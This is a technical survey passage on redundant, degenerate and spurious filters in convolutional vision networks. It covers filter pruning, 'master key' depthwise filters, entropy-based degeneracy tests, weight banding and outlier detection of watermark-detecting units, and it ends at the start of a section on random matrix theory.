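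Comparing pairs also misses filters that are combinations of several others. The edge filters on the primary circle all differ in direction, yet each is exactly a weighted sum of a horizontal and a vertical gradient. A stricter rule approximates each filter with a multiple of just one template. This leaves a share of 1 − c² of the filter's squared length unexplained, where c is the cosine similarity between the filter and its template. A diagonal edge filter has a similarity of 0.71 to either gradient, so half of its squared length is unexplained, and two templates are far too few under this rule.

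A reconstruction error measured on the weights doesn't show whether the missing part matters to the network. To find out, one has to change the network and test it.

### Pruning as a test of redundancy

Engineers prune filters mainly to make networks smaller and faster, but if a pruned network stays accurate, that is also evidence that the removed filters were redundant. Many early methods removed the filters with the smallest norms. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2018) argues that this works only if norms vary widely and the smallest are close to zero. But in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, most norms lay between 0.8 and 1.0. The paper proposes instead removing the filters that others could most easily replace.

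The geometric median of a set of points is the position with the smallest total distance to all of them. Finding it exactly is slow, so He and colleagues looked for the filter with the smallest total distance to the other filters in its layer. Take four filters with two weights each: (1, 0), (4, 4), (5, 4) and (4, 6). A rule that removes the filter with the smallest norm removes (1, 0). The filters' total distances to the others are 17.4, 8.0, 8.9 and 10.9 respectively, so the geometric median rule removes (4, 4) and keeps (1, 0), the most unusual of the four.

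At the end of every training epoch, He and colleagues set a fixed share of each layer's filters to zero and then continued training. With a share of 30%, the accuracy of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.20% to 91.09%. A norm-based method that saved the same amount of computation reached 90.83%. The accuracy of a 32-layer network fell from 92.63% to 92.31% with their method and to 92.08% with the norm-based one. Removing 30% of the filters lowered accuracy by about one point or less, which suggests considerable redundancy. Their method beat the norm-based one by only about a quarter of a point, which is similar to the variation between training runs.

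Later comparisons also found little difference. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the accuracy losses of He and colleagues' geometric median method and its competitors as generally similar, although it saved more computation on one large network. *Neural Network Compression Framework for fast model inference* (2020) reports slightly higher accuracy with the geometric median than with pruning by norm. In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) tested six criteria under the same conditions. They chose at random how many filters to remove from each layer and used the criterion to decide which ones. The newer criteria, including the geometric median, did about as well as the simple L1 and L2 norms.

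One reason may be that different pruning criteria often select the same filters. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) found that several widely used criteria rank filters almost identically. The norm and the geometric median can agree because random filters with many weights are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes the squared distance between two filters approximately the sum of their squared norms. The filter with the smallest norm then also has the smallest total distance to the others, so both criteria remove it.

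Retraining complicates using pruning to measure redundancy. Li and colleagues note that cutting 30% of the computation from MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, can raise its error to 90% without retraining. They also found that longer retraining strongly improves the final accuracy. Accuracy before retraining shows whether the network could already do without the removed filters. The test is much easier after retraining, because the remaining weights can learn to make up for the loss.

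### Clusters among depthwise filters

A depthwise convolution applies one spatial filter to each input channel, and a separate pointwise convolution mixes the channels at each position. With 768 channels and 7×7 filters, an ordinary layer has about 29 million weights, while the depthwise version has about 630,000, including the pointwise weights. The filters are also easier to study because the spatial patterns and the channel mixing are in separate weights.

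Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million 5×5 and over a million 7×7 trained depthwise filters from public image classifiers. They centred every filter and scaled it to length 1. For each size, they then trained an autoencoder that compressed every filter to a single number between 0 and 1, so it had to arrange all the filters along a line.

They converted 500 evenly spaced codes along this line back into filters. Some stretches showed clear patterns, and they labelled the ten most common by hand. These were positive and negative versions of five shapes: a spot with a contrasting surround, a cross, a horizontal gradient, a vertical gradient and a second derivative, which responds to bars. The spot resembles a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one. Neuroscientists use this function and its derivatives to model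 cells in the visual system of mammals.

They then compared each trained filter with the filters rebuilt from 10,000 codes. They counted a 7×7 filter as successfully classed if its best cosine similarity was above 0.7. For 5×5 filters they raised the threshold to 0.8, because vectors with fewer entries tend to be closer in angle. Of the two modern depthwise networks ConvNeXtV2 Tiny and ConvMixer, they classed 97.33% of the filters in the first but only 56.64% in the second.

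Chance can't explain these shares, because at most about 1 in 9,000 random 7×7 filters would pass, even with 10,000 filters to match against. But passing requires only a loose resemblance. A filter that just meets the threshold has a similarity of 0.7 to its match, which leaves 51% of its squared length unexplained. A share of 97% therefore shows that nearly all the filters resemble a familiar pattern, but not that the pattern could replace them.

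Babaiee and colleagues report that more accurate models generally had a larger share of classifiable filters, and they suggest a link to generalisation. But their figures show the reverse within each of the four model families, where the larger version had the smaller share. In ConvNeXtV2, for example, Huge has a smaller share than Tiny but is more accurate (86.3% against 83.0%).

| Family (trained on ImageNet-1k) | Smaller version | Larger version |
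|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | Tiny: 97.33% | Huge: 82.08% |
| ConvNeXt | Tiny: 95.21% | Large: 91.26% |
| HorNet | Tiny: 80.71% | Large: 68.58% |
| MogaNet | Tiny: 80.82% | XLarge: 55.30% |

Noise seems to explain ConvMixer's low score, since many of its unclassified filters look like blurred versions of the usual patterns. Babaiee and colleagues initialised a ConvMixer with the patterns instead of random values. After 50 epochs its accuracy was 69.01%, compared with 66.35% for a normally initialised one, and 96.03% of its filters passed the test. They ran this experiment only once. The high pass rate is weak evidence that training favours the patterns, because the filters apparently changed little from their starting values.

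The amount of data matters too. When they trained ConvMixer on only ten ImageNet classes, or on CIFAR-10, its filters showed no clear patterns.

### The master key filters hypothesis

The same group then made a broader claim in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2024). They proposed that some sets of filters suit visual data in general, and that depthwise filters tend to converge to them regardless of the data set, task or architecture. To test this, they copied the depthwise filters of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on a different task.

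One experiment split ImageNet into man-made and natural objects. A ConvNeXt Tiny trained normally on natural objects reached 86.9% accuracy. It also reached 86.9% with frozen filters copied from a network trained on man-made objects. Shuffling the copied filters across layers lowered this only to 86.2%, and filling the whole network with filters from the first three layers gave 86.9% again. The network evidently doesn't need a special set of spatial patterns in its deeper layers.

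Transfers between other data sets gave less consistent results. Filters learned from about 2,000 photographs of flowers lowered accuracy on photographs of food by 8.2 points, compared with filters learned from food. Filters learned from 75,000 photographs of food raised accuracy on flowers by 2.5 points. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied data sets produce more general filters. This fits the finding that ConvMixer lacked patterns after training on little data, but it weakens the claim that networks converge to the same filters regardless of the data set. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that filters learned from plenty of images are useful for many visual tasks.

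### The search for eight filters

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of templates that could replace all the 7×7 filters in a trained network. They replaced each trained filter y with its best approximation of the form a·x + b, where x is one of the templates and a and b are numbers fitted to that filter.

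If the template has a mean of zero and a length of 1, the best b is the mean of y, and the best a is the sum of the products of matching entries in x and y. For example, with the template x = (−1, 0, 1)/√2 and the filter y = (1, 2, 4), b is 7/3, or about 2.33, and a is (4 − 1)/√2, or about 2.12. Multiplying the template by a gives (−1.5, 0, 1.5), and adding b gives about (0.83, 2.33, 3.83). The remaining error is about (0.17, −0.33, 0.17), which accounts for 3.6% of the squared length of the centred filter. After repeating this for every template, one keeps the closest fit.

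Because a can be negative, one template covers both a bright spot on a dark surround and its reverse. Adding the shift b to all 49 weights is the same as adding a flat filter, which responds to the sum of the values beneath it. Each replacement is therefore a mixture of one template and a flat filter, so the flat filter is, strictly speaking, a ninth pattern in the set.

The search began with 50 templates spaced evenly along the line of codes from a new autoencoder. Babaiee and colleagues removed templates from this set one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the accuracy of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. They added four close variants of each of the best ten and repeated the search, which led to a set of eight. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after the replacement, with no retraining:

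| Templates | ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | ConvNeXtV2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original filters) | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 25 evenly spaced | 66.9% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| 10 evenly spaced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes scores 0.1%. Eight random templates reduced both ConvNeXtV2 networks to that level, so the fitted values of a and b can't preserve accuracy on their own. Ten evenly spaced templates are a harder baseline because they come from the same line of codes, but they also failed in both networks. HorNet kept 66.3% with the same ten templates, so ConvNeXtV2 probably relies on some pattern that evenly spaced templates don't capture.

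Tiny's score is somewhat inflated because the search used Tiny's accuracy to choose the templates. Huge and HorNet Tiny are a fairer test. Huge, which has 49,632 depthwise filters, lost only 3.5 points, and HorNet Tiny, which has a substantially different structure, lost 6.3. These are strong results for eight patterns, but the losses also show that the differences between the trained filters and their replacements affect accuracy.

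### Training with the eight filters frozen

A network that has adapted to thousands of slightly different filters may perform worse when they change, even if it could have learned to work with fewer. Babaiee and colleagues therefore trained new networks in which every depthwise filter was one of the eight and stayed fixed, apart from a bias for each filter. The networks don't need the multiplier a, because the mixing weights that follow can absorb it.

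With the frozen filters, ConvNeXtV2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary version, or 82.9% for the ordinary version with an extra stage of pretraining. ConvNeXtV2 Large reached 85.4% with the frozen filters, while the ordinary version reached 84.5% without the extra pretraining and 85.8% with it. HorNet Tiny fell from 82.3% to 81.8%. Replacing the filters in a trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny lowers its accuracy by 6.3 points, so the trained network makes some use of more than eight filter shapes, but a network can reach almost the same accuracy without that variety.

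The eight filters helped most on small data sets, probably because a few thousand images are too few to learn clean filters. A small ConvNeXt trained on 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs identified the breed 36.3% of the time. It reached 56.0% with frozen filters from a network trained on ImageNet, and 66.4% with the eight. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, accuracy was 96.3% with the eight filters, slightly below the 96.9% from ordinary training.

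These comparisons lack an important control, a network trained with eight random filters frozen in the same way. Eight random filters fail when put into an already trained network, but a new network could learn mixing weights that suit them. In the MNIST experiment described earlier, a network with a frozen random first layer matched a normally trained one. ImageNet is a much harder task, so the result may well differ. Without this control, it's unclear how much of the frozen networks' accuracy depends on these particular eight filters.

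### A mathematical model of the filters

In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) tried to describe the eight filters with formulas from scale-space theory, the study of images at different levels of blur. Under certain assumptions about what a visual system should do, such as treating all directions alike, the theory gives the Gaussian blur and its derivatives as the natural first step in processing an image. A Gaussian blur weights each cell by exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre and σ sets the width.

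Let T be a version of this blur designed for a grid of cells, with m as the horizontal position and n as the vertical one. The models are as follows, with the number of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny's 6,624 filters that Lindeberg and colleagues assigned to each group:

| Filters | Model | Effect | Filters assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | T(m + 1, n) − T(m, n), and versions for the other three directions | One-sided gradient | 674 |
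| 5–6 | (T(m + 1, n) − T(m − 1, n))/2, and a vertical version | Centred gradient | 859 |
| 7 | The unchanged image minus a multiple of the second derivatives of T | Sharpening | 915 |
| 8 | T | Blur | 4,176 |

Measurements of the learned filters fit these models fairly well. A pure one-sided difference is centred half a cell from the middle of the grid, and filters 1 to 4 were off-centre by 0.56 to 0.69 cells. In theory, the spread of a centred gradient, measured as a variance, should be twice as large along its direction of change as across it. The ratios for filters 5 and 6 were 2.08 and 2.05.

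Lindeberg and colleagues chose the widths in six ways and put each set of formulas into a trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny. Without retraining, the best set reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the eight learned templates. The irregular details that the formulas leave out evidently matter to a network that has already adapted to its filters.

Training with frozen filters nearly closed the gap. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 82.55% with the formulas, 82.70% with the eight learned templates and 82.79% with ordinary filters. However, all the other weights started from a pretrained network, and each position received the formula closest to the filter that a fully trained network had there. When Lindeberg and colleagues also allowed the widths to change, accuracy rose only to 82.61%, although the widths of the blur filters came to vary a great deal. Those 4,176 filters are therefore better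 described as a family of blurs than as copies of one filter.

### How far the result extends

The case for universality is strongest for 7×7 depthwise filters in networks trained on large collections of photographs. The eight templates came from a search on one ConvNeXtV2 network and worked in larger ones and in HorNet. A search on the smaller ConvNeXtV2 Pico produced a similar set. But the earlier clustering results suggest that other networks would fit less well, since almost half of the filters in ConvMixer and in the largest MogaNet failed even a loose test of resemblance. The scale-space study isn't an independent confirmation, because two of its three authors also worked on the search for the eight filters.

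Babaiee and colleagues saw no recognisable patterns in random samples of filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, three families of ordinary convolutional networks. They compared the filters only by eye, which can miss structure. In VGG16, for example, the circle of edge filters appeared only after a density cut. Still, nobody could sort most of those filters into a few visible clusters, as one can with ConvNeXt's filters.

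Even where the result holds, it applies to only a small part of the network. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny has 28 million weights, and its depthwise filters contain about 325,000 of them, or just over 1%. Each replacement filter also keeps two fitted numbers, a and b. The weights that mix the channels, which make up most of the network, are unchanged.

A network with few spatial patterns can therefore still have many features. A horizontal gradient would respond to the side of an animal when applied to a channel that marks fur, and to the side of a wheel when applied to one that marks wheels. Mixing the filters' outputs adds further variety. In theory, a horizontal and a vertical gradient can be combined into a gradient in any direction, and the difference between two opposite one-sided gradients is a second derivative. Lindeberg and colleagues caution that this describes the filters only as a population,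 because in a real network each filter acts on a different channel before the mixing step combines their outputs.

The mixing weights also transfer differently from the depthwise filters. In the master key filters study, Babaiee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, copied its mixing weights into a new network, froze them and trained the rest on CIFAR-10 again. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 87.7%, whereas the same procedure with the depthwise filters gave 97.1%. Babaiee and colleagues suggest that the new filters may not have adapted well to mixing weights that had been trained alongside a different set. Because the task hadn't changed, the drop isn't evidence that the mixing weights hold more specialised features.

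## Finding degenerate and spurious filters in vision networks

Eight templates can replace thousands of trained filters with a modest loss of accuracy, but that doesn't make the replaced filters faulty. Researchers use the word "spurious" for three faults. A filter may have stayed near its random starting values or shrunk to almost nothing during training. It may duplicate others in its layer. Or it may be well trained and unlike any other filter, but detect an artefact of the training images, such as a watermark that appears on many pictures of one class.

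An analyst can find untrained filters from the weights alone by comparing them with random filters, and duplicate filters by comparing them with the rest of the layer. Finding units that detect artefacts such as watermarks requires running inputs through the network, because their weights can be as large and orderly as those of a unit that responds to fur, and because whether a watermark is irrelevant depends on the task.

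### Near-zero filters and variance entropy

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) proposes two statistics for finding degenerate layers. Both treat each 3×3 spatial filter in a layer as a data point.

Layer sparsity, S, is the share of spatial filters whose nine weights are all close to zero. In a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022), the two researchers set the limit for "close to zero" at 1% of the largest absolute weight in the layer. For example, a layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 8,192 spatial filters. If its largest absolute weight is 0.5, the limit is 0.005. If 2,048 of the filters have no weight with an absolute value above that limit, S is 0.25.

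Variance entropy, H, measures how evenly the filters vary. One applies PCA to the layer's n spatial filters. The explained-variance ratios a₁ to a₉ are the shares of the variance along the nine principal components. Then

H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ

Suppose one component explains 90% of the variance and the other eight explain 1.25% each. The large component contributes −0.9 × log₁₀ 0.9, or 0.0412, to H, and each small one contributes −0.0125 × log₁₀ 0.0125, or 0.0238, so H is about 0.23. If all nine components explain equal shares, H reaches its maximum of log₁₀ 9, about 0.95. Raising 10 to the power of H gives an effective number of independent patterns, which is 1.7 in the first case and 9 in the second.

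Gavrikov and Keuper interpret an H near zero as low diversity, because most filters are then scaled copies of one pattern. They interpret an H near the maximum as a sign that the filters are random. How near it must be depends on n, since a small random sample will vary more in some directions than in others by chance. To find the threshold, they drew sets of between 2 and about 2 million Gaussian filters, repeated each draw 1,000 times and recorded the lowest H for each n. They then fitted a curve to these minima:

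T(n) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89 (log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31

A layer counts as random if its H is above the threshold T(n), which is 0.72 for 16 filters, 0.90 for 64 and 0.95 for 2,048. Slight unevenness in how much variance each component explains is enough to stop a large layer from counting as random. For example, H drops to the threshold when one component explains 15.5% of the variance and the others explain equal shares of the rest.

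### What the statistics can miss

The limit for near-zero filters applies to a whole layer, which is risky because of the scaling symmetry of ReLU networks. If one unit's incoming weights were 1,000 times smaller and its outgoing weights 1,000 times larger to compensate, all of its spatial filters would count as near-zero. A spatial filter's size relative to the others in the same unit is better evidence of whether it is negligible. The unit adds the filters' outputs together, so a relatively tiny filter hardly affects the sum unless its input channel carries very large values.

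Variance entropy also depends on scale, because large filters account for more of the variance. For example, a layer might have 1,000 random filters of norm 1 and ten filters of norm 30 that share one pattern, five of them with the sign reversed. The ten large filters account for 90% of the total squared weight, so H is about 0.21. This indicates low diversity, even though 1,000 of the 1,010 filters are random.

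Filters can also have a low H without being copies. Edge filters spread evenly around the primary circle all differ in direction, but they vary along only two components, so their H is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. Even exact copies may be useful if they act on different input channels. For instance, ConvNeXt's depthwise filters fall into a few clusters, yet the network performs well.

Looking for duplicate units requires comparing all of their incoming weights. The follow-up paper does this by measuring a layer's orthogonality, which is one minus the average absolute cosine similarity between its units. For example, the units A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, −3) have pairwise similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so their orthogonality is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A value near 0 would mean all the units compute the same thing at different strengths.

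A high H is also ambiguous, because highly structured filters can produce it. Suppose every filter in a layer has a single non-zero weight, equally often positive and negative, and equally often in each of the nine cells. Each filter shifts its input by at most one pixel, but all nine components explain the same share of the variance, so H is at its maximum. H also describes a whole layer, so it can't identify a few untrained filters among many trained ones.

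### Results from 647 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper collected 647 networks trained for 11 tasks on 71 data sets. More than half were ImageNet classifiers. The networks contained 1,464,797,156 spatial filters of size 3×3 in 21,436 layers.

Mean sparsity was 0.12, but it varied widely between layers. In 56.5% of the layers, fewer than 1% of the spatial filters were near zero, while in 9.9% of the layers more than half were. The average H was 0.69, equivalent to about five independent patterns, and it fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in the deepest.

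These averages partly depend on which networks the collection included. To study the effect of excess size, the two researchers had trained many of the networks themselves on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered these networks oversized because even the smallest version of most architectures performed almost perfectly. The oversized networks had more near-zero filters than the ImageNet classifiers, especially in deep layers, and their entropy H fell faster with depth, coming close to zero in some deep layers.

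The comparison with ImageNet classifiers mixes differences in architecture, image size and training, but comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 avoids this problem. Both datasets have 60,000 images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. The same networks, trained with the same settings, degenerated more on CIFAR-10, so task difficulty affects how much of a network goes unused.

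Gavrikov and Keuper connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains many smaller ones and that training succeeds through one of them. On this view, degenerate filters belong to the parts that turned out to be unnecessary. They presume that regularisation then produces the near-zero filters. Weight decay, for example, keeps shrinking weights that don't help fit the training examples, so an unused filter can end up near zero instead of staying random.

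Networks trained on medical images were also outliers, with extreme average sparsity over the last 80% of their depth. This may matter because engineers often fine-tune an existing network for a new task by training it further on a small data set. Gavrikov and Keuper argue that models with many degenerate layers are questionable starting points. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from the filters and not from the accuracy of fine-tuned networks.

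### Adversarially robust networks

Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier misclassify it. Adversarial training defends against this by generating such images and training the network to classify them correctly. In a follow-up study, Gavrikov and Keuper collected 71 networks trained to resist such changes and compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same 13 architectures.

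The robust networks generally had fewer near-zero filters, higher entropy and more orthogonal units. In the ordinary networks, one principal component explained 67% of the variance among the filters, while the variance was spread more evenly in the robust ones. In the last convolutional layer of one large network, most of the ordinary filters looked like blurs, whereas the robust ones had more varied shapes.

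The difference between the two distributions of filters shrank as the data sets became harder. Gavrikov and Keuper measured it as 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet, where zero means the distributions are identical. The ImageNet networks averaged 2 million spatial filters, compared with 9 million for the CIFAR networks, so they probably had less spare capacity that could degenerate.

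Adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. Some of the robust networks were trained on additional images, but the ordinary CIFAR networks trained for comparison were not. More data could make filters more varied even without adversarial training. Varied filters also aren't enough for robustness, since ordinary ImageNet classifiers scored very well on all three measures and still failed under attack.

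An exception to this pattern is that a layer can look badly degenerate by its sparsity and still be an important part of the network's defence against adversarial attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) shows an adversarially trained network with only three non-zero filters in its first layer, which act as thresholds. Suppose a unit adds up the colour channels at one position and has a bias of −0.3. Sums of 0.1 and 0.2 both become 0 after the ReLU, so an attack that changes one into the other has no effect on the unit's output. Almost all of the robust CIFAR networks in the follow-up study also had many filters of this kind in their first layer.

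### Thresholds and false alarms

The randomness threshold has a clear basis because an analyst can generate as many untrained filters as needed. Gavrikov and Keuper found no comparable reference for low diversity or high sparsity, and suggest choosing those thresholds case by case. In one experiment, they used thresholds of 0.5 for entropy and 0.14 for sparsity, based on averages in their own collection.

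In that experiment they removed degenerate layers and compared the remaining filters across tasks and types of image. They had proposed that most of the differences between groups of networks came from degeneration, but found no clear correlation between a group's share of degenerate layers and its distance from the other groups. They suspect this is because their thresholds were poorly justified. Degeneration may instead explain less of the difference than they had thought.

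The randomness test gave a false alarm on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), a smaller study of 391 networks by the same two researchers, found that discriminators' filters followed an almost Gaussian distribution, close to random initialisation. The larger study found the same.

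Gavrikov and Keuper's explanation is that these discriminators are "confused" because the generator's images have become too good. But a confused discriminator must have learned something useful earlier, because the generator improves by using its judgements. Its filters may look untrained because training moved the weights only slightly from their starting values, or because the learned patterns happen to vary evenly in all directions. Comparing the weights with a saved copy of the initial ones would show how far they moved. Replacing the trained filters with new random ones would show whether the discriminator still relies on the trained ones. Random-matrix tests offer a finer comparison because they use the individual singular values instead of a single summary of them.

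The test works better for finding models whose trained weights failed to load. Gavrikov and Keuper identified and discarded such models by the Gaussian shape of their untrained filters. In these models, H stays above the threshold in every layer and almost no filters are near zero.

For near-zero filters, a similar check is to prune them and measure the network's accuracy without retraining.

### Weight banding

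Some useful patterns look like faults. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe one that they first took for a bug. In the last convolutional layer of many ImageNet classifiers, the weights form horizontal stripes. No single weight is unusual, so a test for extreme values would miss the pattern.

To see the stripes, Petrov and colleagues took the weights that connect each unit to the previous layer and used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the input channels to three. This method approximates a table as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. The researchers displayed the three patterns as red, green and blue. Stripes appeared in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

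Unlike those three networks, AlexNet has no pooling step between its last convolutional layer and its first fully connected layer. In modern classifiers this step is usually global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over the whole image, discarding all positional information. Petrov and colleagues proposed that banding preserves some of this information. A striped filter responds differently to what is above and what is below, but ignores horizontal position.

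They tested this by training a simplified network with one change at a time:

| Change | Result in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal bands |
| Training images rotated by 90° | Vertical bands |
| No global average pooling | No bands |
| Averaging along each row only | No bands, but clear bands one layer earlier |

The rotation rules out a numerical error, because such an error would not be expected to turn with the images. It also shows that the architecture isn't the only cause. Vertical position must also be useful to the network, as it is in photographs because their tops and bottoms usually differ. Removing the pooling step gave the final layer 49 times as many weights and caused overfitting, so that comparison isolates the cause less well than the rotation does.

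Petrov and colleagues then made both changes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotation turned the bands in all three networks. Removing the pooling step eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so the hypothesis is incomplete.

Banding also affects the entropy test. In a perfectly striped 3×3 filter, the three weights in each row are equal, so only three numbers can vary and H can be no higher than log₁₀ 3, or 0.48. This may contribute to the fall in average entropy towards the end of networks. An unusual pattern that affects a whole layer is best compared with the same layer in other networks of similar design. The unexplained patterns in VGG16's deeper layers may also need experiments like these before anyone can call them noise.

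### Units that detect artefacts

Some ImageNet photographs carry watermarks, though the dataset has no category for them. If watermarks are more common in one class, a network can use them as a shortcut for recognising that class. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) looks for units that detect such artefacts by finding those that behave unlike the others in their layer.

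The researchers begin by generating several images for each unit. Starting from random noise, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each image to increase the unit's activation. The researchers then run all the images through the network and record how strongly every unit responds to every other unit's images. Because this needs no data set, it can reveal features missing from the analyst's own images. For example, one unit in CLIP, a network that matches images with text, appears to detect *Star Wars*. The ImageNet pictures that activate it most are misleading because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* images. The method is not strictly data-free, however, because it still runs inputs through the network.

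The responses give a distance between any two units. Suppose unit i's own images produce average activations of 10 in unit i and 2 in unit j, while unit j's own images produce 1 in unit i and 8 in unit j. The cosine similarity of (10, 2) and (1, 8) is 0.32, so the distance is √(1 − 0.32) / √2, or about 0.58. Two units that respond identically have a distance of 0. A layer-wise version uses the responses of every unit in the layer instead of just these two.

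An outlier test then picks out the isolated units. Bykov and colleagues mostly used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

To check the method against a known answer, they trained one ResNet18 on 200 classes of photographs and the ten MNIST digits, then tried to identify the digit outputs among the 210. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the test ranks a random digit output as more unusual than a random photograph output. Guessing would score 0.5.

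| Distance between units | Needs a data set | Average of five outlier tests | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activations | Yes | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Real images, pairs | Yes | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Real images, layer-wise | Yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Synthetic images, pairs | No | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic images, layer-wise | No | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The method works without data, but the choice of outlier test matters as much as the choice of distance. With one of the other tests, simple correlation also scored 1.00. The task was also fairly easy, because white digits on black look very different from photographs and the network had explicit labels for them, whereas a watermark detector is a hidden unit with no corresponding label.

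### Watermark detectors in public networks

Bykov and colleagues then applied the layer-wise synthetic distance to four public networks and inspected the images of the flagged units:

| Network | Units in the layer | Flagged | Reported detectors of written characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| DenseNet121, looser limit | 1,024 | 35 | 2 |
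| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

The synthetic images of unit 154 in ResNet18 contained shapes like Chinese characters. To check this, Bykov and colleagues added random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary photographs. The unit's activation separated the edited copies from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. This is good evidence that the unit detects characters, but weaker evidence for the outlier test, because the researchers chose to test characters after seeing what the flagged unit responded to.

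Most flagged units had no reported connection with characters, so an analyst has to inspect each one. In CLIP, the strongest outlier detected white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things. A rare feature can isolate a unit as much as an artefact can, and an analyst needs to know the task to tell them apart.

The method also missed some detectors. Several of unit 154's nearest neighbours also responded to Chinese characters, but the test didn't flag them. Similar units make one another look less isolated. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if an artefact affects a large share of a layer. With the strict limit, the test missed a unit in DenseNet121 that detected Latin letters.

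That unit recognised Latin text with an AUROC of 0.84, and still reached 0.81 after Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned all of the network's weights on chest X-rays. An artefact detector learned from web photographs can therefore survive in a medical classifier. These results don't show whether the classifier uses the detector, but one could test this by switching the unit off or adding text to the X-rays.

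### Later methods and planted artefacts

Few later papers report comparable detection rates. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the search for outliers from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. It also states an assumption behind such searches, that the network is large enough to have several similar units for most concepts. A unit with no near-copies then stands out. In a small network, even useful units might have no near-copies.

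Another weakness of DORA is that it relies on the inputs that activate a unit most. Bykov and colleagues themselves show that ResNet18's "Siberian husky" output responds most strongly to dog sleds and also scores snowy backgrounds highly. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) argues that looking only at the highest activations discards information, and uses other activation levels to find spurious patterns in photographs of faces and birds.

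*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives the clearest later measurement. It studied a network that tended to predict the class "rook" when an image had a watermark. The method learned a set of directions from the training images, and one of them located the watermark with an intersection over union of 0.85. This is the area where the detection and the watermark overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 would be a perfect match. The direction detects the watermark well, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, so the score doesn't show how often an analyst without that knowledge would single it out.

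*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) scores how much a network relies on parts of an image outside the labelled object. The scores can also reveal watermarks, but they require images with the object marked and describe the network's response to an image rather than the role of a unit.

Planting artefacts in the training data makes it possible to measure detection properly. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes a suitable design. It adds one of three watermark patterns to every training image of the digit 6 and trains five networks for each pattern. One test set keeps the link between the watermark and the digit, while another puts watermarks on 20% of images from all classes. A drop in accuracy on the second set would indicate that a network relies on the watermark. Applying an outlier test to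 these 15 networks, and to matching networks trained without watermarks, would give a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

Changing a suspect unit's activation can show what it does. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) studied an artefact that arises inside the network, not in the data. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and a few patches end up with unusually large internal values. In one version of CLIP, the study selected the ten neurons with the highest average activations at those patches. Giving these neurons high activations at a randomly chosen patch moved the artefact there. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, so the effect was specific to the selected neurons.

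## Singular values of weight matrices compared with random matrices

Random matrix theory predicts the range of the singular values of an untrained weight matrix, so an analyst can look for individual values outside that range instead of relying on a summary such as variance entropy. The method works on any large weight matrix, including those of language models, which have no spatial filters.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

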